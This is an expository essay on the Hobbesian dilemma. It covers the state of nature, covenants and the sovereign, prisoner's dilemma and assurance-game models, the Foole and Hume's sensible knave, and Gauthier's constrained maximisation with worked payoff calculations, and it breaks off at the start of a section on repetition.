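# The Hobbesian dilemma: why agreements among self-interested agents break down, and how free-riding limits cooperation

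## Hobbes's problem and the concepts needed to state it

The Hobbesian dilemma is a problem in political philosophy about agreements among agents who each pursue their own ends. If no power enforces their agreements, such agents cannot safely rely on one another. But whoever holds that power also has their own ends, and may use it against the people under it. The problem is named after the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a decade of civil war in England.

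In Hobbes's problem, a self-interested agent chooses whatever best serves its own ends, which may be selfish or not. A miser is self-interested in this sense, and so is a charity competing with another for donors. Such agents make instrumental agreements, which each party values only as a means to its own ends. Hobbes's argument concerns whether the parties can rely on these agreements when no authority enforces them.

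### From equality to war

In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes asks how people would live with no common power over them, a condition now usually called the state of nature. He starts from rough equality. People differ in strength, but never by enough to make anyone safe, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. In prudence he finds them more equal still, because prudence is only experience and anyone gets that with time. (His mock proof is that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and there is no better sign of an equal distribution.)

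Hobbes argues that because people are equal in ability, they have equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something they cannot both have, neither has cause to give way, and they become enemies. He names three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (his word for distrust) and glory. These lead people to fight over gain, safety and reputation respectively, and fights over reputation are often about trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

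Hobbes's argument depends mostly on distrust. If someone plants a field and builds a house, others may join forces to take them, and perhaps the owner's life as well. Whoever succeeds is then exposed to the next invader. Because waiting is dangerous, the most reasonable protection is what Hobbes calls anticipation, which means mastering other people by force or trickery until no one left is strong enough to be a threat. Some people also enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Hobbes thinks that those who would happily stay within modest bounds cannot hold out against them for long by defence alone. The argument therefore holds even if most people are not aggressive, because a few conquerors are enough to give everyone else a reason to strike first.

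By "war", Hobbes means any period in which people are known to be willing to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Two neighbours could be at war for years without striking a blow. Much of the damage comes from what people never attempt. Nobody farms, trades by sea or builds when they are so unsure of enjoying the results, and life is, in the book's best-known phrase, "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

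Hobbes expected readers to doubt this, so he offered some evidence. Even in a country with laws and armed officers, a man arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night and locks his chests inside his own house. Hobbes asks what such a man must think of his fellow citizens, his children and his servants. The example shows that people who cannot tell the thief from the rest take precautions against everyone, which is about as much as Hobbes needs. It does not show that everyone is a villain, since an occasional thief is reason enough to lock a door. Hobbes also points to kings, who have no power above them and keep forts, garrisons and spies on their frontiers, and to the way people live during a civil war. He did not believe that the whole world had ever been in the state of nature at once. His claim that many peoples in America had no government beyond small families is second-hand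 and contemptuous in tone, and carries little weight by itself. On the narrower question of violence, the political scientist Keohane (2014), in *Hobbes's Dilemma and the Liberal Quest for World Order*, a lecture on international politics, takes modern anthropology to have shown that stateless societies lose far more of their people to warfare than societies with states do, though he gives no figures.

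### Laws of nature, and the sword

People in this condition have good reason to want out of it, and Hobbes thinks they can work out how by reasoning. In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, chapter 14, he defines a law of nature as a general rule, found by reason, that forbids a person to do what destroys his own life. The first law is to seek peace as far as there is hope of obtaining it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is that a person should be willing, when others are too, to give up his right to all things and keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. Others must be willing too because someone who gives up this right alone makes himself prey. A third law, which Hobbes adds in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15, is that people perform their covenants.

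A covenant is an agreement in which at least one party is trusted to do its part later. Buying bread on credit involves a covenant, unlike buying it with cash, because the baker trusts the buyer to pay later.

Hobbes says that these laws are improperly called laws, since they are really "theorems" about what helps people preserve themselves. They always bind a person to wish that everyone would observe them, but they bind him to act on them only when he has sufficient security that others will do the same, because someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would ruin himself. An agent with no moral feeling could therefore accept all of these laws and still not act on them in the state of nature.

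The gap between accepting a rule and acting on it opens widest for whoever has to perform first. He has no assurance that the other will follow, and in Hobbes's phrase he "does but betray himself to his enemy". So a covenant of mutual trust in the state of nature becomes void upon any reasonable suspicion, and each party is the judge of its own suspicions. Hobbes looks for something inside people that might hold them to their word and finds only two candidates. One is pride in not needing to break it, which he thinks too rare to count on. The other is fear. Fear of God has some force, hence the practice of swearing oaths, but fear of the other party does little among rough equals, who cannot tell which of them is stronger until they have fought. What Hobbes asks for instead is quite exact: a coercive power whose punishments are greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their covenants.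 (He has a separate reply to the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever breaking it pays.)

"Covenants, without the sword, are but words," Hobbes writes in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, chapter 17. He then rejects several lesser substitutes for a permanent enforcer. A small alliance invites attack, because a slight addition to the other side is enough to give that side victory. A large multitude also fails if each member follows his own judgment, since the members get in one another's way and, once the common enemy is gone, turn on each other. Unity under one command for a single war lasts only as long as the war. And if a great multitude could keep the laws of nature with no power over them, then so could all mankind, and nobody would need government.

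The remaining option is for everyone to give their strength to one man or one assembly. Each person in effect agrees with every other to give up the right of self-government to this man or assembly, on condition that the other does the same. The sovereign is the person or assembly that holds this combined power and is strong enough to enforce agreements on everyone in the group. Hobbes allows that sovereigns also arise by conquest, when the defeated submit in exchange for their lives.

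The covenant that creates the sovereign is awkward for this argument, because people make it before there is a sovereign to enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* answers on Hobbes's behalf that if the sovereign's power will cover either everyone or no one, nobody can enjoy the peace while staying outside that power, so each person does better with a sovereign. I think this is only a partial answer, because people may agree that they want a sovereign and still fight over which one, since different candidates favour different subjects.

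### The other side of the dilemma

Hobbes's sovereign makes no covenant with the subjects. Chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, gives two reasons. Before the sovereign exists, the multitude is not yet a single body that could contract with anyone. And if a subject later alleged a breach, no judge above both parties could settle the dispute, so they would be back to settling it by force. This is consistent with Hobbes's view that promises among equals are only words without an enforcer, since nobody could enforce the sovereign's own promise.

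Keohane argues that because people are self-interested and afraid of one another, they have no security without government, but for the same reasons they must expect a ruler with unlimited power to be predatory. They would prefer to govern themselves, but they face a high chance of sudden death unless they submit to someone whose actions they cannot control. Keohane's example is Libya, which went from some forty years of Gaddafi's dictatorship to something close to anarchy. He thinks states face only the first half of this dilemma, the lack of security without government, because there has never been a world government to fear.

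Hobbes accepted the danger posed by the ruler because he thought the worst a government does to its people is hardly noticeable compared with the miseries of civil war. Most later writers did not, and Locke, Montesquieu and the American founders looked for ways to divide power so that its holders would check one another.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, from twentieth-century game theory, is a simple model of this problem between two parties. A prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate rooms and offers each the same deal. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both kept silent than if both confessed. In the general model, each player either cooperates (keeps the agreement) or defects (breaks it). In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

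| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so Row does not need to guess what Column will do. An action is *dominant* if it is better for a player whatever the others do. The game is symmetrical, so defection is dominant for Column too, and both players defect and get 1.

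Joint defection is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If Row alone switched to cooperating, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. A choice can be part of an equilibrium without being dominant. If two friends have agreed to meet at one of two churches, they are in equilibrium when both go to the same one, but neither church is a dominant choice, because the best place for each to go depends on where the other goes.

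In the table, joint defection gives each player 1, while joint cooperation gives each player 2. Economists call joint defection Pareto-inferior because another available outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. According to the philosopher Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, dominance and Pareto-inferiority together capture everything important in the game. For a single play, only the order of the payoffs matters. Their sizes begin to matter when one adds them up over several rounds or weighs them by probabilities.

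Hobbes's argument translates fairly directly into these payoffs. Cooperating means laying down one's arms or performing one's part. A person who does so alone gets 0, and in the war of all against all each person gets 1. Hobbes also requires a punishment greater than the benefit of breach. Defecting gains a player exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so a sovereign who reliably fines every defector more than 1 makes cooperation dominant. With a fine of 1.5, defecting against a cooperator yields 1.5, which is less than the 2 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −0.5, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. The translation assumes that people in the state of nature rank the outcomes in this order, which is open to dispute.

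### Self-interest without selfishness

Although Hobbes gives some excuse for reading this as a theory about selfish people when he says that the object of every voluntary act is some "good to himself", the problem can arise without selfishness. Pettit shows this by changing the prosecutor's offer. His two prisoners are perfect altruists, each caring only about the other's sentence. The prosecutor tells each of them that confessing will shorten the *other's* sentence, from a quarter of the full term to nothing if the other keeps silent, and from the full term to three quarters if the other confesses. Each therefore confesses out of kindness, and both serve three quarters of the term. Had both kept silent, each would have served only a quarter, which both would have preferred as altruists.

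In both cases, the parties have different goals. If both prisoners had the same goal, such as the lowest average sentence, the problem would go away. Hobbes makes a similar observation about bees and ants, which live together peacefully without a sovereign. He says their common good does not differ from their private good, so each serves the whole by following its own inclination. Human beings, by contrast, compare themselves with one another, compete for honour and disagree about how to run things. Their agreement is artificial, unlike the natural agreement of bees.

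This makes the problem much more common than a theory of egoists would suggest. Pettit points out that people look after their families, countries and causes, and set up institutions to pursue separate ends on their behalf, as when shareholders appoint a board or workers join a union. A loyal trustee bargaining for a beneficiary can be no better able to rely on the other side's promise than a selfish person would be.

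### Three separate questions

*Leviathan* runs together several things that can go wrong, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

When an agreement has only two parties, each can usually tell who broke it. Whether a party keeps the agreement depends on what it would gain by breaking it, what it expects the other to do, and whether the two will meet again.

A large group can provide too little of a good that all its members want, because one member's contribution may make almost no difference to the result. Each member can then reason that his own share is unnecessary if enough others contribute and wasted if too few do. This can happen without anyone breaking a promise, since the members may never have made one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Hobbes's civil peace as a good of this sort, which people produce by not attacking each other.

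An enforcer of agreements must have a reason to do the work, limits on how it uses its power, and resources. Those resources have to come from people who would each prefer that someone else supply them. Hobbes argued that rulers impose their heaviest burdens because subjects are reluctant to pay for their own defence, so the ruler must take from them in peacetime what he will need in war.

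## Why a promise alone gives a self-interested agent no reason to perform

Suppose the two players in a prisoner's dilemma meet beforehand and promise each other to cooperate. Both have good reason to promise, since joint cooperation gives each 2 and joint defection only 1. But the promise doesn't change the payoffs, so each still gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Philosophers call this the compliance problem, because an agent can benefit from making an agreement and also from breaking it.

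*The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma* (Haji, 1989) describes two bank robbers, Butch and Sundance, who expect the prosecutor's offer and agree before the robbery that neither will confess if the police catch them. The agreement does not help, because each robber does better by confessing if the other keeps it.

Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, distinguishes two ways an agreement could bind the parties. It could remove the option of defecting, as Odysseus did by having his sailors tie him to the mast, or it could change the incentives so that cooperating becomes the better choice. A bare promise does neither. Hobbes remarks in *Leviathan* that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word".

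Many people dislike breaking their word, and they will keep it if that dislike outweighs the extra 1 they would gain by defecting. But the dislike changes the payoffs, because Haji stipulates that the numbers must cover everything the parties have at stake, including any feelings of comradeship. A promise can move people who already care about promises, but the compliance problem concerns parties who value the agreement only as a means to something else.

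### Performing in turn

In many agreements one party has to deliver before the other. If the first party does nothing, no exchange takes place and each has a payoff of 1. If the first party performs, the second can either perform too, which gives each of them 2, or give nothing in return, which gives the second party 3 and the first 0. The second party prefers 3 to 2, so it would not perform. The first party can work this out in advance, and since it prefers 1 to 0, it does nothing. Each party therefore gets 1 instead of 2, even though neither has cheated the other.

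When both parties act at once, each has a reason to defect whatever it believes about the other, but when they take turns, the first would gladly perform if it trusted the second. If the first party thinks the second will perform with probability x, its expected payoff is 2x from performing and 1 from doing nothing, so it should perform whenever x is above one half. The whole problem is the second party's freedom to cheat, which also hurts the second party, since it would get 2 instead of 1 if it could make itself unable to cheat. Promising not to cheat doesn't solve this, because a party that intends to cheat can make the same promise.

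Hobbes gives the example of a captor who releases a prisoner of war in return for a promise to pay a ransom later. Once the prisoner is home, the captor has done his part and has no hold over him. Hobbes maintains that the prisoner is obliged to pay, even though he promised out of fear and even in the state of nature, because he received his life in exchange. Prisoners have reason to want this to be true, since captors would not release them if they expected not to be paid. But this gives a prisoner who is safe at home no reason to pay, because his captor has already let him go.

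Hobbes also limits which suspicions can cancel a covenant. They must come from a new fact or a new sign that the other party will not perform, because whatever did not stop a man from promising should not stop him from performing. This limit fits poorly with the payoffs above. The second party already had a reason to cheat when the two made their agreement, so the first party needs no new fact to worry that the second will cheat.

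### The Foole

In chapter 15 Hobbes asks whether the second party to a covenant can reasonably break it after the first has performed. He attributes the argument for breaking it to the "Foole", who has said in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people call it injustice to break them. But he asks whether injustice may sometimes agree with the reason that tells each man to seek his own good, particularly when the prize is very large, such as a kingdom, and would put him beyond the reach of other people's blame and power.

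Hobbes cites two precedents for the Foole's argument. The pagans believed that Jupiter had deposed his own father, yet they also believed that he punished injustice. English law, as the jurist Coke reported it, held that if the heir to the crown was condemned for treason, he would still inherit it, and the condemnation would lapse at that moment.

Hobbes replies, first, that we should judge an action by what the agent could foresee. A man who does something he can expect to destroy him acts unreasonably, even if an accident turns it to his advantage. Second, nobody in a state of war can survive without allies, and someone who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. No group formed for protection would admit or keep him except by mistake. He will die if they leave him out, and he cannot reasonably count on other people's mistakes to save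 him.

This reply appeals only to the Foole's own interest, so it applies to self-interested agents. The second performer has a reason to perform because it will need help from others later. (The next section covers how far repeated dealings and reputation can supply such a reason.) But the reply works only if other people find out about the breach. The Foole states his view in his heart and only "sometimes also with his tongue". If he keeps it to himself and breaks covenants only when nobody will know, he has declared nothing, and his allies have no reason to expel him.

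Whether the second party benefits from cheating depends heavily on the chance of discovery. In the payoffs used here, it gains 1 by cheating. If losing its allies would reduce its payoff by 50, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is below 1 in 50. People accept small risks of death for quite ordinary gains, for example when they go to sea to trade, so it would not be enough for Hobbes to answer that the loss is death and that no gain is worth any risk of it. A cheater can also sometimes foresee other people's errors. A steward who has kept the accounts for twenty years may know very well which entries his master never checks.

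A breach can also be so profitable that the breaker no longer needs allies, or can buy new ones. Hobbes argues against gaining sovereignty by rebellion because the rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to depose him in the same way. But a general with a loyal army and a weak king may find the odds good, and he may be willing to accept the risk of being deposed later. At most, Hobbes shows that rebellion is usually unwise. The Foole could accept this, because he only claimed that injustice is *sometimes* reasonable. Haji, who inclines to the Foole's side, concludes that people may sometimes have to act either immorally or irrationally.

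### Hume's sensible knave

David Hume described a more careful version of the Foole in 1751. His "sensible knave" thinks that honesty is the best policy as a general rule but takes advantage of the exceptions. The knave takes Hobbes's reply into account by keeping his covenants whenever a breach might be discovered, so he has a good name and many allies. He cheats when he is confident that he can do so safely.

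The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hume admitted it would be hard to find an answer that satisfies a man who thinks the knave's reasoning needs one. A man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost one of the main motives for being honest. This may explain well why most people are honest, but it does little to help someone who has to rely on an agent without that reluctance.

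The encyclopedia contrasts two older ways of reconciling self-interest with justice. Hobbes relies on external penalties. Socrates, in Plato's *Republic*, argues that justice is a harmony of the soul and so part of a person's own good, which means that the knave is wrong about what is good for him. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier instead left the agent's ends and the penalties unchanged and asked whether a self-interested agent should reason differently about how to pursue those ends.

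### Constrained maximisation

Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, describes Gauthier's aim as giving the Foole a moral answer, whereas Hobbes gave him a political one. Gauthier distinguishes two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever best serves its own ends on each occasion, so it keeps an agreement only when that is to its advantage. A *constrained maximiser* keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with people it expects to do the same, even when it could do better by cheating. It acts like a straightforward maximiser with everyone else, so it does not leave itself open to exploitation.

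Mintoff reduces Gauthier's long definition of a constrained maximiser to a simple test for cases like the prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser estimates the chance that the other party will cooperate, and cooperates if doing so is worth more than joint defection. If that chance is 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.6 (0.8 × 2) and defecting is worth 2.6 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1). A straightforward maximiser compares these two values and defects. A constrained maximiser compares 1.6 with the 1 it would get if nobody cooperated, and cooperates. A first performer makes the same comparison, but a constrained maximiser makes it when it could also cheat.

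Gauthier's argument for constraint starts with an agent choosing, before any dealings take place, whether to be a straightforward or a constrained maximiser. He first assumes that agents are *transparent*, meaning that each can see for certain which kind the other is. Everyone then defects against a straightforward maximiser, who always gets 1. A constrained maximiser gets 2 when it meets another of its kind, because each will offer the other an exchange that nobody would offer a known cheat, and 1 otherwise. If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser averages 1.5. Constraint does better as long as there is any chance of meeting another constrained maximiser.

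### When constraint pays

Real people are not transparent, so Gauthier goes on to treat them as *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork but not with certainty. Two constrained maximisers may therefore fail to recognise each other and miss the chance to cooperate, or a constrained maximiser may trust a straightforward one and lose by it.

To simplify the calculation, let exploiting someone be worth 1, the largest payoff. Joint cooperation is worth u″, joint defection u′, and being exploited 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, the straightforward maximiser exploits the other with probability q. In all other cases, both defect and get u′.

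A constrained maximiser therefore starts from u′. It gains u″ − u′ whenever it meets its own kind and they recognise each other, which happens with probability rp. It loses u′ whenever it meets a straightforward maximiser and trusts it, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Its expected payoff is:

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximiser also starts from u′, and gains 1 − u′ whenever it meets a constrained maximiser and exploits it:

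u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Constraint pays if the first expression is larger than the second. Taking u′ from both sides and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting a cooperator relative to the gain from mutual cooperation. The second term adds the loss from being exploited, and it grows as straightforward maximisers become more common.

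Dividing the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 by 3 gives u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/3. The first term is then 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r. If half the population is constrained, p/q must exceed 3, so constrained maximisers must recognise each other more than three times as often as they fall for a cheat. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the two kinds of agent do equally well, with 0.4 each. If p rises to 0.8, a constrained maximiser gets about 0.43 and a straightforward one still gets 0.4. The required ratio changes a great deal with the make-up of the population:

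| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 |
| 1/4 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 2.33 |
| Close to 1 | 2 |

The required ratio also depends on the gain from cooperating. If joint cooperation were worth only 1/2 instead of 2/3, p/q would have to exceed 6 when half the population is constrained.

### Whether it pays to fake it

An obvious objection is that an agent could get the benefits of appearing constrained without being constrained. If straightforward maximisers can pass for constrained ones perfectly, they exploit constrained maximisers as often as constrained maximisers cooperate with one another, so p/q is 1. The condition then fails, because the first term on the right is always above 1. Faking would therefore be the better strategy even in a population made up almost entirely of constrained maximisers.

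Gauthier therefore needs sincerity to make a visible difference. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, states the premise that, among translucent agents, I am more likely to pass for a constrained maximiser if I am one. This is plausible for human beings, many of whom lie badly, especially to people who know them well. But the difference has to be large enough. In the worked case, sincerity has to make the favourable kind of recognition three times as common as the harmful kind of mistake.

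This is harder than it sounds, because two constrained maximisers must each recognise the other, whereas a cheat only has to fool one person. If people correctly identify a constrained maximiser nine times out of ten, and their judgments are independent, two constrained maximisers will recognise each other 81% of the time, so q must be below 27%. If people are right only six times out of ten, mutual recognition falls to 36% and q must be below 12%.

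These figures follow Gauthier in assuming that both constrained maximisers defect when only one recognises the other. But the one who recognised the other would cooperate, and the one who did not would defect and exploit them by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation to the model and examines the limits on the values that measure translucency. Such exploitation does not necessarily count against constraint. With the payoffs used here, the exploiter gets 1 and the victim 0, an average of 1/2, which is better than the 1/3 each would get from joint defection.

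Gauthier accepts that constraint benefits an agent only where constrained maximisers are reasonably common and reasonably good at telling each other from impostors. Constrained maximisers have good reason to get better at this, but impostors have just as good a reason to get better at deceiving them, and the model does not determine which side will succeed. Mintoff points out that Gauthier compares only two dispositions, so the comparison cannot show that constraint is better than every alternative. The model omits the sensible knave, for example, who keeps nearly all his agreements and so looks much more like a constrained maximiser than a habitual cheat does. If others cannot tell the difference, he gets the same offers as a constrained maximiser and also gains a little from the agreements he breaks. Mintoff expects that, with more dispositions to choose from and less transparency, some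 disposition other than straightforward maximisation would still be rational, though he does not think it would be Gauthier's.

### Whether readable agents need to be constrained

Haji raises the opposite worry, that straightforward maximisers will also cooperate when agents are easy to read. Suppose Butch and Sundance can each tell whether the other will stay silent. If Butch plans to confess, Sundance sees this and confesses too. Butch can therefore expect the good outcome if he stays silent and the bad one if he confesses, so he stays silent out of plain self-interest, without needing a special disposition.

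The same reasoning can work when agents are only partly readable. *Translucent Players* (2016) models people in social dilemmas who believe there is some probability, α, that others can see what they intend. Suppose a player is sure that the other will cooperate unless it sees a betrayal coming. In the original payoffs, cooperating is then worth 2, while defecting is worth 3 if the other does not notice and 1 if it does, or 3 − 2α on average. The player does better by cooperating if α is above one half.

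But the intention to cheat has to show before the other party acts. Once a first performer has delivered the goods, it is too late for it to respond to anything it sees in the second performer's face, and a straightforward maximiser will keep the goods and not pay. This is the case in which Gauthier's disposition would make a difference. The first performer has to judge today what the other party will do tomorrow, when cheating will pay, and so it has to read the other's character as well as its present intention. (The nearest thing to full transparency is a pair of computer programs that can read each other's code, which a later section discusses.)

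### Waiting for the other to move

Gauthier assumes that two constrained maximisers who recognise each other will cooperate. Mintoff shows that this does not follow from the definition. Each cooperates if it expects the other to cooperate, and each knows this about the other. But they could still both expect defection and defect, just as they could both expect cooperation and cooperate.

One could instead define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers. Two of them would then certainly cooperate, but the definition is circular and gives no independent way of identifying one. The philosopher Richmond Campbell, whose proposal Mintoff discusses, proposed avoiding this by defining constrained maximisers as people who are ready to return cooperation when they perform second, and who cooperate with anyone they believe to be ready to do the same. Others could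 observe this disposition, and it is the quality that a first performer needs to find in a partner.

Another problem is that Gauthier's agent chooses its disposition while treating everyone else's as fixed. Mintoff finds this inconsistent, because Gauthier says that rational agents deciding whether to cooperate must take into account that others are choosing too. Gauthier says the choice of disposition is only a device for showing which disposition is best to have, but Mintoff argues that the same question then arises about having a disposition. Franssen concludes that Gauthier's argument applies at most to a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers.

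By the condition derived above, if p/q is 3, constrained maximisers do better than cheats only where more than half the population is already constrained. If people tend to adopt whichever disposition does better, a population that starts above one half will move towards universal constraint, and one that starts below it will move towards none. The first constrained maximiser in a population of cheats does worse than the cheats whenever q is above zero, because it has nobody to cooperate with and sometimes trusts a cheat. So even if Gauthier is right about a society where trustworthy people are common, he has not shown how self-interested agents could get there from Hobbes's state of nature.

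### When the moment comes to keep the agreement

Suppose, though, that it is best to be a constrained maximiser. Suppose also that the other party has performed, nobody is watching, and the agent would gain by cheating. Gauthier holds that keeping the agreement is still rational, because a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that is rational to have. Darwall (1986) explains in *Rational Agent, Rational Act* that Gauthier moves from the claim that agents should accept constrained maximisation to the claim that it is the correct theory of rational conduct.

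Many critics deny that an act is rational just because it was rational to become disposed to do it. Suppose an eccentric patron can detect sincerity and will pay a fortune tonight to anyone who sincerely becomes disposed to walk home barefoot through the snow tomorrow. It may well be rational to acquire the disposition. But tomorrow the money will already be in the bank, and the walk will only hurt. It seems odd to call the walk rational because it was profitable to become the sort of person who would take it. An agent who performs second is in much the same position, since it already has what it wanted from the agreement.

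Haji objects that Gauthier asserts the link between rational dispositions and rational choices without arguing for it. He adds that a straightforward maximiser considering whether to become a constrained one can see that it would later have to act against its own standard of reason. To make the change, it would have to care more about doing best on the one occasion when it chooses its disposition than on each occasion afterwards, and Haji sees no reason why it should.

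Gauthier answers that a fully rational agent can reflect on how it deliberates and change it. An agent that went back to calculating its own advantage once its partner had performed would never have been constrained, and partners able to recognize this would have refused to deal with it. An agent therefore has good reason to want to be one that does not recalculate, but the critics can accept this and still deny that it has a reason to perform once its partner has done so. Gauthier and his critics disagree about whether rationality belongs to single acts or to the way of deliberating that produces them, and comparing payoffs cannot settle that. For a party deciding whether to perform first, whether the other party will recalculate matters more than who is right about rationality.

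Uzan-Milofsky thinks that most people will naturally follow their own interest when it conflicts with the mutual interest, and she doubts that calculation alone can change this. By 1993, Gauthier had given up several key points of his theory, though he kept looking for a moral answer to the Foole. He also came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong place to start, and that a theory of cooperation has to solve an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

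## Trust, repetition and reputation: when an agreement can enforce itself

In an assurance game, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate does best to cooperate too. So if people in Hobbes's state of nature are in a prisoner's dilemma, a sovereign has to make defecting worse for each of them than cooperating, but if they are in an assurance game, he only has to make each person confident enough that the others will cooperate.

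### Which game Hobbes describes

Schaefer and Sohn (2021) report in *Unravelling into war* that John Rawls called the state of nature the classic example of a prisoner's dilemma, and that Gauthier agreed. Critics object that this reading leaves out fear. Distrust drives Hobbes's argument for war, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma defects whether or not he trusts the other. Hobbes's modest people would also rather live beside a peaceful neighbour than conquer him, which is not how players in a prisoner's dilemma rank the outcomes.

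An assurance game gives such a modest person these payoffs:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 1 |

If the neighbour will cooperate with probability x, a modest person expects 3x from cooperating and 2x + (1 − x) from defecting, and so should cooperate when x is at least one half. Joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria. Two people who want peace and would never exploit each other can still end up fighting because neither is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

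The philosopher Michael Moehler, whose reading Schaefer and Sohn discuss, argues that assurance is the only problem people have to solve to leave the state of nature. He points out that Hobbes's second law of nature (give up your right to all things if others do) is separate from his third (perform your covenants). In his view, the second law raises the assurance problem, and the compliance problem appears only once society exists.

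Schaefer and Sohn agree that trust is central, but they think Moehler's game is too simple. It has no aggressors, although Hobbes says some people enjoy conquest. And because peace is also an equilibrium, the game does not show that war must follow, which is what Hobbes thought he had proved. They add that people could avoid the bad outcome by talking to each other or disarming one at a time. Talk may help less than this suggests, because someone who plans to attack also gains if his neighbour disarms (a payoff of 2 instead of 1), so he has reason to make the same promises as an honest person.

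Hobbes may be describing more than one game. Eggers, in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, complains that most commentators conflate the problems of pre-emptive violence, keeping covenants and setting up a sovereign. Two armed neighbours may well be in an assurance game, while someone who has bought bread on credit has an incentive not to pay. Both motives can appear in one exchange. In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) attribute defection by the party who performs second to greed, and refusal to perform first to fear. Reassurance would change what the fearful party does, but it would only increase the greedy party's opportunity to defect.

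### How a few aggressors make everyone defensive

Chung (2015) argues in *Hobbes's State of Nature* that, for Hobbes, the main cause of conflict is uncertainty, not egoism. He models the state of nature as a game of incomplete information, in which each player knows its own preferences but not the other's. Some players are modest and others are "dominators", who attack no matter what they expect the other player to do.

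A small change to the table shows why a few dominators can matter so much. Suppose a person who is attacked while unprepared gets −98 instead of 0, because he will probably die. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if the neighbour has at least a 0.99 probability of cooperating. If two people in every hundred are dominators, and nobody can tell which, that probability is at most 0.98 even if everyone else is peaceful. Every modest person therefore attacks first, and nearly all the fighting is between people who would have preferred peace.

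Chung shows that war is the only equilibrium if dominators are common enough or if people value their lives highly enough. Schaefer and Sohn reply that he can derive war from an arbitrarily small share of dominators only by assuming that people value their lives arbitrarily highly. Hobbes did not assume this, since he wrote that the pains of life can lead people to count death among the goods. Someone who valued his life that much would also refuse to take the slightest risk to help anyone else, which is an odd assumption for a model meant to avoid relying on egoism. But the objection rules out only the extreme case. If being caught unprepared usually means death, a fairly small share of dominators is still enough to lead to war.

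The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf got a similar result from computer simulations in which players with varied preferences learn from experience which choices work best for them. Even a tiny share of dominators pushed the whole population towards war, but there was no war without them.

Schaefer and Sohn's own model produces war with no dominators. The material payoffs are the usual prisoner's dilemma values of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but people also care about inequality. A person with modesty α ≥ 0 values an outcome at his own material payoff minus α times the gap between the two players' payoffs. Attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 3 − 3α to him and mutual peace is worth 2, so he prefers peace if α is above 1/3. Someone below 1/3 always defects. He takes no pleasure in conquest, but he doesn't mind inequality enough to pass up the extra material payoff. Someone above 1/3 cooperates if the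 chance that the other will cooperate is at least 1/2 + 1/(6α).

Suppose modesty (α) is spread evenly through the population from 0.2 to 1, and nobody can observe anyone else's. One sixth of people have α below 1/3 and will defect, so at most 83% can cooperate. But people with α below 0.5 cooperate only if the chance that the other person will cooperate is higher than 83%, so they defect too, which leaves 62.5%. Even the most modest people, with α = 1, need a 67% chance, so nobody cooperates. Schaefer and Sohn compare this with the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, which collapses because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones.

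Schaefer and Sohn prove that when modesty is spread evenly up to 1, any share of people below 1/3, however small, has this effect. The result depends on how modest the rest of the population is, and they accept that it holds only if people are not too altruistic. If modesty ran from 0.2 to 2, the unravelling could stop with five sixths of the people still cooperating. The result also requires everyone to follow the whole chain of reasoning and to know that everyone else does, which is a lot to expect of frightened people. Still, the model shows that an agreement can fail even though most parties would keep it if they were sure of the others.

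### What repetition changes

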